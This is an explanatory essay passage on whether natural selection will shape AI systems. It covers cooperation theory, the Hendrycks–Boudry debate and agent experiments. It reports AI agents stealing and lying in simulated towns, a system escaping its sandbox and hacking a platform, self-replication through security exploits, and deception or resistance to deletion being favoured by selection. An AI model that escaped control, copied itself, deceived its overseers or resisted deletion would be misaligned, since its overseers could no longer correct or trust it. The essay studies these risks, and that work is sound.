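The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), set out five ways this can happen, each with a simple condition. The oldest is kin selection. Relatives are likely to carry the same inherited tendency to help, so helping them can spread that tendency. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, says that this works when r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins, which is why the biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that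 he would jump into a river to save "two brothers or eight cousins". (Lo and Zhao's 2026 model of selection among AI systems includes a condition that resembles Hamilton's rule.)

The other four conditions can hold among unrelated individuals. In direct reciprocity, w is the chance that the same two individuals will meet again. In indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, q is the chance of knowing how the other individual has behaved. Population structure helps cooperation when each individual interacts with only k neighbors, because cooperators can then form clusters and help one another. Group selection favors cooperation when groups of cooperators outgrow other groups, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

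| Mechanism | Condition | If help costs 1 and is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Siblings should help each other, but cousins shouldn't |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | The chance of meeting again must exceed 25% |
| Reputation | q > c/b | The chance of knowing the other's record must exceed 25% |
| Population structure | 1/k > c/b | Each individual must have fewer than four neighbors |
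| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | The largest group size must be less than three times the number of groups |

These conditions come from very simple models, and meeting one of them makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

### What people can offer in return

Hendrycks thinks reciprocity will protect people only while they are useful to AIs. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to give back. He expects AIs far more capable than people to see us in much the same way.

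But the condition for reciprocity depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, and greater ability can lower both. A very capable AI may gain little from a person, but helping them may also take almost no resources. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce and the customer pays a cent for it, the trade is worthwhile however clever the AI is. But if another AI would pay two cents for the same effort, serving the person means giving up that income. In Hanson's Malthusian economy, where minds earn only enough to cover their running costs, an AI that kept choosing the lower-paying customer would go broke.

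People can also offer AIs things other than work. They own the data centers and decide which models get copied. That decision affects a lineage's spread more than any labor people could offer, and the critics base their claim that people are domesticating AI on it. So reciprocity can protect people well as long as they keep their property and their control over copying. If they lose both, reciprocity gives AIs no reason to return them.

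Reputation might protect people for somewhat longer. Few parents would hire a babysitter who is cruel to animals, even though the animals can't complain. Similarly, AIs might avoid an AI that cheats people because they would expect it to cheat them too.

### Whether AIs can check one another's dispositions

People judge character from behavior because they can't look inside one another's heads. An AI could instead show a possible partner its instructions and parameters, or let the partner run a copy of it through thousands of test situations. If such checks worked, q would be close to 1 even between strangers, so AIs could cooperate at their first meeting.

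Nobody can yet read a model's dispositions reliably from its parameters. An AI could also show one set of parameters and run another, or behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Better methods might solve these problems, but people wouldn't necessarily benefit. Their brains can't be inspected in the same way, so they would look like risky partners. AIs that could inspect one another would also have less need to watch how other AIs treat people. They might learn that a partner cheats people but never AIs, and still be willing to work with it.

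### Copies, kin and rival groups

Hendrycks argues that kin selection would make AIs favor one another, because keeping people alive does not spread an AI's own information. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the cost-benefit ratio must exceed relatedness, but his conclusion also follows from the correct version. If the relatedness between a person and an AI is zero, kinship gives the AI no reason to sacrifice anything for that person.

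Exact copies have a relatedness of 1 when the rest of the population is unrelated to them, so selection favors any help between them in which the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Like the members of Shulman's superorganisms, such copies could be as loyal to one another as the cells of a body. But relatedness has to be measured on whatever successors inherit, and relative to the rest of the population. If every agent runs the same model and only their instructions differ, selection acts on the instructions, so two agents with different instructions are rivals rather than kin, even though they share a model.

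Group selection could favor cooperation that includes people if groups of people and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to do better once people stop adding value. He also warns that group selection makes competition between groups harsher, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

Nowak's condition is hard to meet when groups are large and few. Ten companies with a million agents each would give n/m = 100,000, so the benefit to the recipient of help would have to be more than 100,001 times the loss to the helper. That assumes agents inside a company vary and multiply independently. A company could avoid the problem by starting all its agents from one version it has checked, because selection inside the company would have no differences to act on. This would make the agents work for the company's success, which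 may or may not be good for everyone else.

### Morality and reason

Hendrycks argues that more intelligent AIs would reason their way to treating people well only if three things are true: there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for people, and AIs that know them will act on them. Someone who gave each an independent 80% chance would give all three together only a 51% chance.

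He finds the second especially doubtful. An AI trying to maximize total pleasure might replace people with AIs that need less space and energy. One that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would refuse to lie to people or kill them, but it might not care much whether their lives went well.

AIs can learn morality from humans instead of having to discover it themselves. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how to treat people, and developers then train them further to behave well. Human sympathy probably evolved among people who depended on one another, yet it extends to strangers and pets. An AI's learned kindness might be equally broad. Such kindness could last a long time under selection if it put AIs at little competitive disadvantage, but it would become less common if the disadvantage were large and nothing else made up for it. The treatment of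 farm animals suggests that people are less likely to act on sympathy when doing so would raise the price of food.

### Cooperation across generations of agents

Experiments have begun to test how AIs treat one another under selection. The experiments below include no people whom the agents could help or exclude, so they are relevant to only half of Hendrycks's argument.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice as much. Agents never met the same partner again, but donors could see what the recipient had recently given, and to whom. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations,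 and there were five runs for each of three models that are now old.

Recipients got twice what donors gave up, so reputation could support cooperation if agents knew a partner's record more than half the time, and they almost always did. But only agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative over the generations, and in just three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its units in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, average wealth declined in all five runs.

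Selection may explain only part of this. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in six of the ten generations. New Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents tended to be less generous. This second effect belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they couldn't rigorously separate selection from transmission.

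*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) included a control that helps with this problem. The experimenters gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by altered copies of profitable ones. In one market, agents paid fines for wrong answers, and in another they paid for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they produced. In the control, the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. Each version had ten runs of 25 rounds.

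Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines for mistakes. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market with charges for length, because agents that wrote less also worked less carefully. With random copying, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may have improved them without selection. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and had no memory, so they couldn't have been scheming. Although the experiment tested arithmetic rather than morality, a habit of careful honesty could disappear in the same way if it took extra words.

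### When the future is short

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested direct reciprocity in seven evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of 12 strategies, including two language models. The tournaments had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next.

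After each move, a match ended with a fixed probability that the models knew. Tit-for-tat, a classic strategy, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, constant defection earns 5 points once and 1 point per move afterward, while constant cooperation earns 3 points per move. If w is the chance of another move, cooperation earns more when

3/(1 − w) > 5 + w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 1/2. The table gives expected totals, ignoring a cap of 30 moves, alongside the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

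| Chance that the match ends after each move | Cooperating with tit-for-tat earns | Defecting against it earns | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Final copies of Gemini and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% | 2 and 3 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% | 2 and 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% | 16 and 0 |

When matches were likely to be short, Gemini defected almost every time and took over most of the population. GPT kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. The eight other survivors used a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. In such a population, nearly every agent earns about 1 point per move, a third of what it would earn if all cooperated.

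Each tournament ran only once, with models prompted to maximize their scores. Still, the result fits the theory well. Brief, anonymous encounters between agents create selection pressure for defection, and longer relationships can remove that pressure.

Other rules can help too. *CoopEval* (2026) had language models play social dilemmas under arrangements such as contracts, repeated play and reputation, then used replicator dynamics to calculate which models would spread. In one game with contracts, Qwen-30B did second best when all the models were equally common, but this depended on which models it played against. As the population changed, it fell to second worst and eventually lost out to other models.

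### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Even without selection, an agent's behavior can also change depending on which other agents are around it. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post from May 2026, reported that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in a town they shared with other models.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's fuller paper, describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive and could vote on laws. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had the tools to commit all three.

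The ten agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, and all of them survived. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent and two of them thefts. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper counts there. (The company's post puts the town's total at 352.) The paper's count covers punches, thefts and arson, so it can't confirm the claim about intimidation.

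Some agents also behaved better in the mixed town. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The Claude town had the most verified deception of the five, with 18 cases in which an agent falsely pleaded that it had no credits left. The researchers confirmed no such lies by Claude agents in the mixed town, but only two Claude agents lived there, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

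These changes in behavior were not inherited. Nobody copied the successful agents, the models' parameters stayed the same, and no new agent joined any town, although the survivors of the mixed town tried to create one. An agent that steals after living among thieves has adapted to the agents around it. That change would matter for evolution if later agents inherited it, for example if someone copied the agent's memories into new agents or trained the next model on its records.

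Habits seemed to spread between agents within a town. In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. But the published figures come from one run per town, and Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models. Three crimes by one agent are also very little evidence.

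### People and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has suggested that selection might bind people and AIs together. Evolution has several times combined separate organisms into a new individual whose parts reproduce together. For instance, the cells of plants and animals descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether the growing interdependence of people and AI could lead to something similar.

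Rainey made the original proposal, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), before large language models were widely used. The paper describes a hypothetical society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and gives each child a copy of the algorithms on its parents' devices. Children would inherit a combination of human and AI traits. If people with some combinations had more children than others, selection would act on the human and AI together.

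He illustrates the idea with an experiment in which his colleagues put a green and a red strain of bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the contents of 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the wells at random, the green strain took over everywhere within 35 rounds because it grew faster. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived. This result is somewhat encouraging, because people would probably be the slower-growing partner in a pairing with AI. But the red bacteria survived because the experimenters wanted a mixture, and the experimenters selected for none of their traits except color.

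Rainey's revision, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), distinguishes three routes. In the first, AI systems that don't reproduce change which people do well, but this doesn't create a new kind of individual. In the second, AIs that reproduce on their own form a partnership with people, like two species in a symbiosis. In the third, AI becomes part of what children inherit, as in the 2023 proposal. In 2023 he called some such transitions "imminently realizable," but he now describes the analysis as speculative.

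The third route would be slow. Even with a 10% advantage, a pairing that started with one family in a thousand would need about 1,800 years to reach a majority. Businesses could change much faster. Rainey points out that companies compete but don't normally reproduce. But if a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI, owners could copy that AI into a new company and recruit people to work with it. Competition would favor the combinations of AI and people that copy themselves most reliably, and he expects those combinations to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's decisions.

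Sharing a fate with people would give an AI a reason to keep them alive, but it wouldn't give people control. When the two microbes merged, one became the cell's nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI wouldn't protect them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* says the outcome depends on governance.

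Selection on such pairs would preserve human usefulness more reliably than human values. A company of this kind might keep a worker's curiosity because it leads to new products, and keep her healthy because illness is expensive. It would have no such reason to preserve her wish to spend afternoons with her children or her willingness to refuse an order she thinks is wrong. These traits would last if customers rewarded them or if people kept enough power outside the company to insist on them.

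## The critics' case that AI is bred by people and not naturally selected

Hendrycks often compares AIs with wild animals, but his critics think dogs and crops are a better comparison. They accept that some AIs will spread more than others, but doubt that this process is strong enough, or undirected enough, to make AIs selfish.

### How much selection is enough

The doubt about strength is older than the chatbots. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was replying to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought that competition for limited resources always creates selection pressure, and Yudkowsky asked how much. (Yudkowsky is now best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but that argument doesn't rely on natural selection.)

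Companies compete, sometimes create subsidiaries and sometimes die, but a subsidiary resembles its parent only loosely, partly because a chief executive can't be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can't accumulate for longer than that. In Yudkowsky's biological example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and copying has to stay accurate throughout before another gene can build on it. Such a gene also has only about a 6% chance of spreading, because most new genes disappear by chance while they are rare.

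Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, but Yudkowsky thinks it explains little of how the survivors work. A round of selection that eliminates half the candidates supplies one bit of information. Ten rounds supply ten bits, enough to pick one design from about a thousand. A complex feature may take hundreds of bits to specify, so human designers must have supplied most of that information.

Self-copying nanomachines would copy themselves far more accurately, but designers could encrypt their instructions so that any copying error would scramble them completely. Every working copy would then carry the same instructions, so selection would have almost no variation to act on. The machines would also run out of material quickly, because fewer than 170 doublings of a single machine would require more atoms than the Earth has. After that, new machines could appear only as old ones died. Yudkowsky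 concludes that evolution can build complex adaptations only if copying is accurate, traits keep affecting reproduction, and much of the population is replaced repeatedly over many generations.

AI meets some of these conditions better than companies do. Copies of a model are exact, and running agents can go through many generations in a day. A developer can also release a new version to millions of users at once, so a new trait doesn't have to survive while it is rare. But there have been only a few generations of major models, and engineers have made large changes between them.

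One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can do harm without building anything complex. If a nanomachine's off switch breaks and its copies inherit the fault, they will keep multiplying after the others have stopped. The objection also applies to AI, because language models can already take shortcuts and flatter their users, and selection only has to make these habits more common. Yudkowsky's conditions are a better reason to doubt that AIs will soon evolve an elaborate survival instinct from nothing than to doubt that existing habits will spread.

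In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that the survival instinct leads animals to try to dominate others, and that AI never needed to evolve this instinct and doesn't have it. Boudry and Friederich note two replies. The first is that an AI might protect itself simply because it can't achieve its goals once someone switches it off. This argument doesn't involve selection, and they set it aside. The second, from Hendrycks, is that AIs are now evolving too, so their different origin offers no lasting protection.

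### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich's 2025 reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies* begins with Godfrey-Smith's idea that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith described "Darwinian spaces", in which each population has a position along several dimensions, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own traits instead of luck. Paradigm cases, such as most animals, lie in one region, away from marginal cases. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

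AI differs from the paradigm cases on most of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss:

| Dimension | Paradigm natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly engineers' deliberate changes, plus unplanned results of training |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small in fine-tuning, but large when engineers redesign a system |
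| Borrowing across lineages | Rare in animals, common in bacteria | Very common, because companies copy one another's methods |
| Foresight | None | Considerable but imperfect, both in making variants and in choosing among them |

These differences make AI a marginal case, but they don't all make it safer. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages borrow heavily from one another. But bacteria also borrow genes, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. Large changes can also introduce a serious fault in a single step. Only foresight gives a clear reason for optimism, and Boudry and Friederich consider it the most important dimension. They think it matters most in choosing among variants, since a breeder can get the desired result even from random mutations.

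### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI clearly qualifies, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. AI still qualifies when software does much of the engineering, as long as people make these decisions.

Domestication meets Lewontin's conditions, as evolution in the wild does, but it can produce opposite traits. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets, and then predicts the traits that unguided selection produces in the wild. Hendrycks had considered the difference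 between natural and artificial selection in an appendix and found it of little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the difference is decisive for which traits result.

The critics also object to calling every successful AI selfish. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because breeders like them. Saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate people by producing cute ears isn't strictly false, but it adds nothing to that simpler explanation.

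Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, depending on what their breeders want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill.

### Fierce competition and safe products

Hendrycks would reply that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that flying became much safer while airlines competed hard. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline with a poor safety record could lose its business. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

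These examples refute the claim that strong competition always selects dangerous products. But airline passengers risk their own lives in a crash, so safety is part of what they pay for. A careless AI assistant's mistakes may mostly harm people other than its buyer. In that case, competition would make AI safer only if laws made companies pay for the harm. Boudry and Friederich name regulation and liability among the conditions for their optimism, so the comparison supports them only to the extent that governments provide both.

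Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. The first is that reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few known dangers, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways. They reply that wide use also leads to many kinds of testing, each of which selects for something people want. The second is that engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand large AI models. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and that although some of their experiments failed, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, this didn't make their crops selfish.

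### If AIs go feral

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning. If AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection could make them aggressive and hard to switch off. They call such AIs "feral", like domesticated animals that have regained control of their own reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich illustrate their point with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a huge walled park, and the winners get to build more robots like themselves. Nobody is running such a park, but Boudry and Friederich don't rule out that a reckless group might set one up, or that AIs might escape by accident.

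The critics also consider AIs that escape human control and then plan their own evolution. They expect this planning to be at least as deliberate as human breeding, and they doubt that a superintelligence would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This is a good reason not to call the process Darwinian, but it offers people little reassurance because they would no longer control the breeding.

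### The warning from evolutionary biology

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI*, a PNAS paper, that feral AI may be close. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios are nearly the same as Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, the paper calls the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe and acknowledges that experiments with self-improving AI mostly take place in sandboxes.

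The paper cites the parasites and cheats that evolved in Tierra as evidence. It also argues that a system doesn't have to be cleverer than people to harm them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. A system doesn't have to be hostile to do harm either. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life by filling the atmosphere with oxygen.

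Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, and his *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same case at greater length. He answers the Tierra example by pointing out that people set the goals in current AI research, even in projects such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The PNAS authors responded on 2 July, and Boudry answered them again in an essay.

### Does greater ability make AI harder to control?

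The PNAS paper's main objection to the comparison with livestock is that breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps an organism escape. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions.

Boudry replies that developers have improved chess computers for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Programmers would have to put it in, or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

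The chess example is good evidence that skilled systems don't automatically seek power. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an AI agent can write software and use the internet. The more such an agent can do, the more ways it has to get around a restriction, whether or not it seeks power.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that people confuse two kinds of goal. Animals have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while an AI has narrow targets that depend on the situation and does nothing unless someone asks it to. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, and that this time doubles about every seven months. Another pointed to a recent incident in which a system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and observed that this took competence but no malice. The incident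 supports the PNAS paper's view of what AI is able to do, but it does not refute Boudry's argument that AI lacks lasting drives.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) supports Boudry's view of desire. Living things have to keep finding food and repairing themselves, so natural selection gave them drives to survive and compete. A language model does nothing to maintain its power supply, and people select it for being useful to them. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and he worries more that it will flatter people and confirm their delusions. But Butler's argument about competition among owners also applies to obedient machines.

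### One breeder or thousands

The PNAS paper also argues that the comparison with breeding assumes central control, and that the spread of open-weight models looks more like ecology than farming. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, and hobbyists, companies and criminals all favor different versions. Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for the ability to hold attention or evade filters.

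Boudry answers that farming was never centralized either. Thousands of medieval breeders produced dogs and crops, often without any plan, and their different aims led to many different breeds. He thinks the same variety makes it less likely that AIs will all become power-hungry. He adds that if some people breed harmful AIs, human intentions are responsible, as they are when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

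Breeders' different aims can cancel out, but not for traits that help with every aim. Some breeders might prefer talkative AIs and others quiet ones, so neither type gains overall, but almost all of them would benefit from an AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. If being hard to remove also gave a system a 2% advantage per generation with every breeder, such systems would become about seven times as common relative to the rest after 100 generations. Whether this trait does give an advantage is an empirical question that can't be settled by pointing to the number of breeders.

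Boudry also concedes more with the tobacco example than he may intend. Cigarette makers wanted profits and didn't want their customers to get lung cancer, but many did anyway. People could likewise breed AI that erodes their values without intending it to.

### Deception and tests

The PNAS paper says that AIs already show some ability to deceive, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks most examples are a kind of storytelling. Language models learn from human writing, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He adds that developers retrain models that behave badly, which puts deception at a disadvantage.

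In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it came from evolution or from training. Boudry responds that real deception requires a stake in the outcome. A moth's false eyespots help its genes spread, but he says a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives. That claim is probably too strong. Developers can retrain away only the deception they notice, so a model that makes poor work look good may please its users and may become the basis for the next version.

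Boudry and Friederich had earlier considered an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They found the idea close to circular because it assumes the AI is already selfish. But selection always starts with variants that already exist, so if training produced even a few such AIs by accident, tests would begin to favor them.

Both sides agree that developers will have to judge AIs mainly by their behavior, because the inner workings are too hard to understand. Müller and colleagues warn that this can miss rare disasters. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see. But misjudging a model can do far more harm than misjudging one dog, because the same model may be used millions of times. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence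 level. At that rate, 100 million uses would lead to about 30,000 serious failures.

### How close is the feral case?

Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. In the other, AI systems copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. The April paper had said that known agents weren't capable of full self-replication, and the July reply acknowledges that the new results didn't come from evolution. A feral population would also have to find computing power, avoid deletion and pass on variations over many generations.

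Boudry nevertheless thinks that AIs will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. One of his readers suggests that they might stay fairly tame at first. Boudry also accepts the warning in the PNAS paper that imperfect control selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one feral copy in 10,000 resists deletion, and each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. If both types copy themselves equally fast between clean-ups, more than 90% of the survivors will be resistant after three.

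He doesn't expect this to end in disaster. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Tame AIs could help hunt down the feral ones. The virus comparison is reasonable as long as feral AIs are no more capable than their hunters. The parasite comparison depends on feral AIs needing people, for example to run power stations and repair servers, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too. AIs that could maintain their own hardware wouldn't need people, just as cyanobacteria didn't need the organisms they poisoned.

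The two sides also argued about COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had asked in their April paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled AI's evolution. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. If he is right, feral AIs may also emerge by a route that nobody is monitoring.

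### Facts, words and the burden of proof

Some of the dispute is about words. Everyone accepts that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, and Boudry and Friederich themselves say that whether breeding counts as "natural selection" is a verbal question. It is also mostly a verbal question whether the users of open-weight models are an ecosystem or a crowd of breeders, and whether an AI with no stake in the outcome can "deceive" anyone. Even if everyone agreed on these terms, they still wouldn't know whether careless assistants will outsell careful ones.

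That is a question of fact, and so is whether people can detect harmful traits before they spread. How close AIs are to going feral is also a factual question, but the two sides have no agreed way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, suggest checking each system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new agents.
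- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Some versions do better than others, for example in the market or at avoiding detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a web browser or cloud services.

An agent with saved memory and internet access already has some of these properties. The critics' case is much stronger if people must approve every new copy than if the agent can start copies on its own and pass on its changes.

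The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish AI. Müller and colleagues think it would be reckless to wait for one. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration by saying that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

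Boudry replies that caution can also kill. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left children blind. But he takes seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks. A rule based only on the worst case can't tell people whether to develop AI or hold it back if both could have terrible results. They would have to compare how likely those results are and what they would lose by taking each precaution.

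Boudry and the PNAS paper both support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Such a ban would do little harm, because few useful products need to copy themselves unsupervised. The PNAS paper also calls for complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would probably end open-weight models as they exist now, so it requires much better evidence that these models are going feral.

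## How values change when models learn from earlier models' outputs

Boudry and the PNAS paper differ on who selects AI systems and how well. But a lineage's values can also change without selection, because a successor may not learn its predecessor's values exactly. This change is the transmission term in the Price equation, and it can occur inside a single company with no rivals.

New models learn from old ones in several ways. Developers use one model to write training examples for another (synthetic data), often so that the new model imitates the old one's answers (distillation). They also use models instead of people to grade answers (AI feedback). New models also learn from earlier models' output on the web.

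These practices are common in 2026, but laboratories seldom publish the proportions, so it is hard to say how common. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) write in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that almost all developers now train their models on preferences between answers, and that earlier models write the candidate answers or help to rank them. They also cite evidence that AI-written text is spreading rapidly online. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that some odd habits of its Gemini models came largely from a teacher model's answers. The open model Olmo 3 learned from the answers of two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

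Training on earlier models' outputs can change a model's values in different ways. The range of views can shrink, until every assistant gives the same answer to a hard moral question. An existing bias can get stronger, so that slightly flattering assistants have very flattering successors. Or a model can acquire a new aim that its training data doesn't seem to contain. Because these changes have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

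### Model collapse

Suppose that a model's answers vary in how cautious they are, and that their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The next model sees n of these answers and fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample's average, m, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from m. For any sample,

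average of (x − m)² = average of (x − μ)² − (m − μ)².

The first term on the right is σ² on average, and the second is σ²/n. The expected variance of the new model is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). With 100 samples, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, and after 100 generations about 37% is left.

A few chains that happen to keep much more pull that average up, and the median chain keeps only about 13%. The center of the distribution also drifts in a random direction, and after 100 generations it is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from where it started. So models could become more uniform and also more reckless or more timid, without anyone wanting these changes.

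Rare views are the most likely to be lost. A view that appears in one answer in 100 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 answers, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds that rare words and phrases also disappear first.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous with a 2024 paper in Nature. They trained each new model on data from the previous one, and later models gradually lost information about the real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains. In the extreme case, a model puts all its probability on a single token, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

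This result depends on throwing the old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors keep growing if synthetic data replaces real data but soon level off if synthetic data accumulates alongside it. The same calculation for the normal distribution shows how large the difference is:

| What each generation learns from | Average variance left after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Typical distance of the center from its start after 100 generations |
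|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last model | 90% | 37% | 0.80 standard deviations |
| All samples so far, including the original 100 | 98% | 98% | 0.13 |
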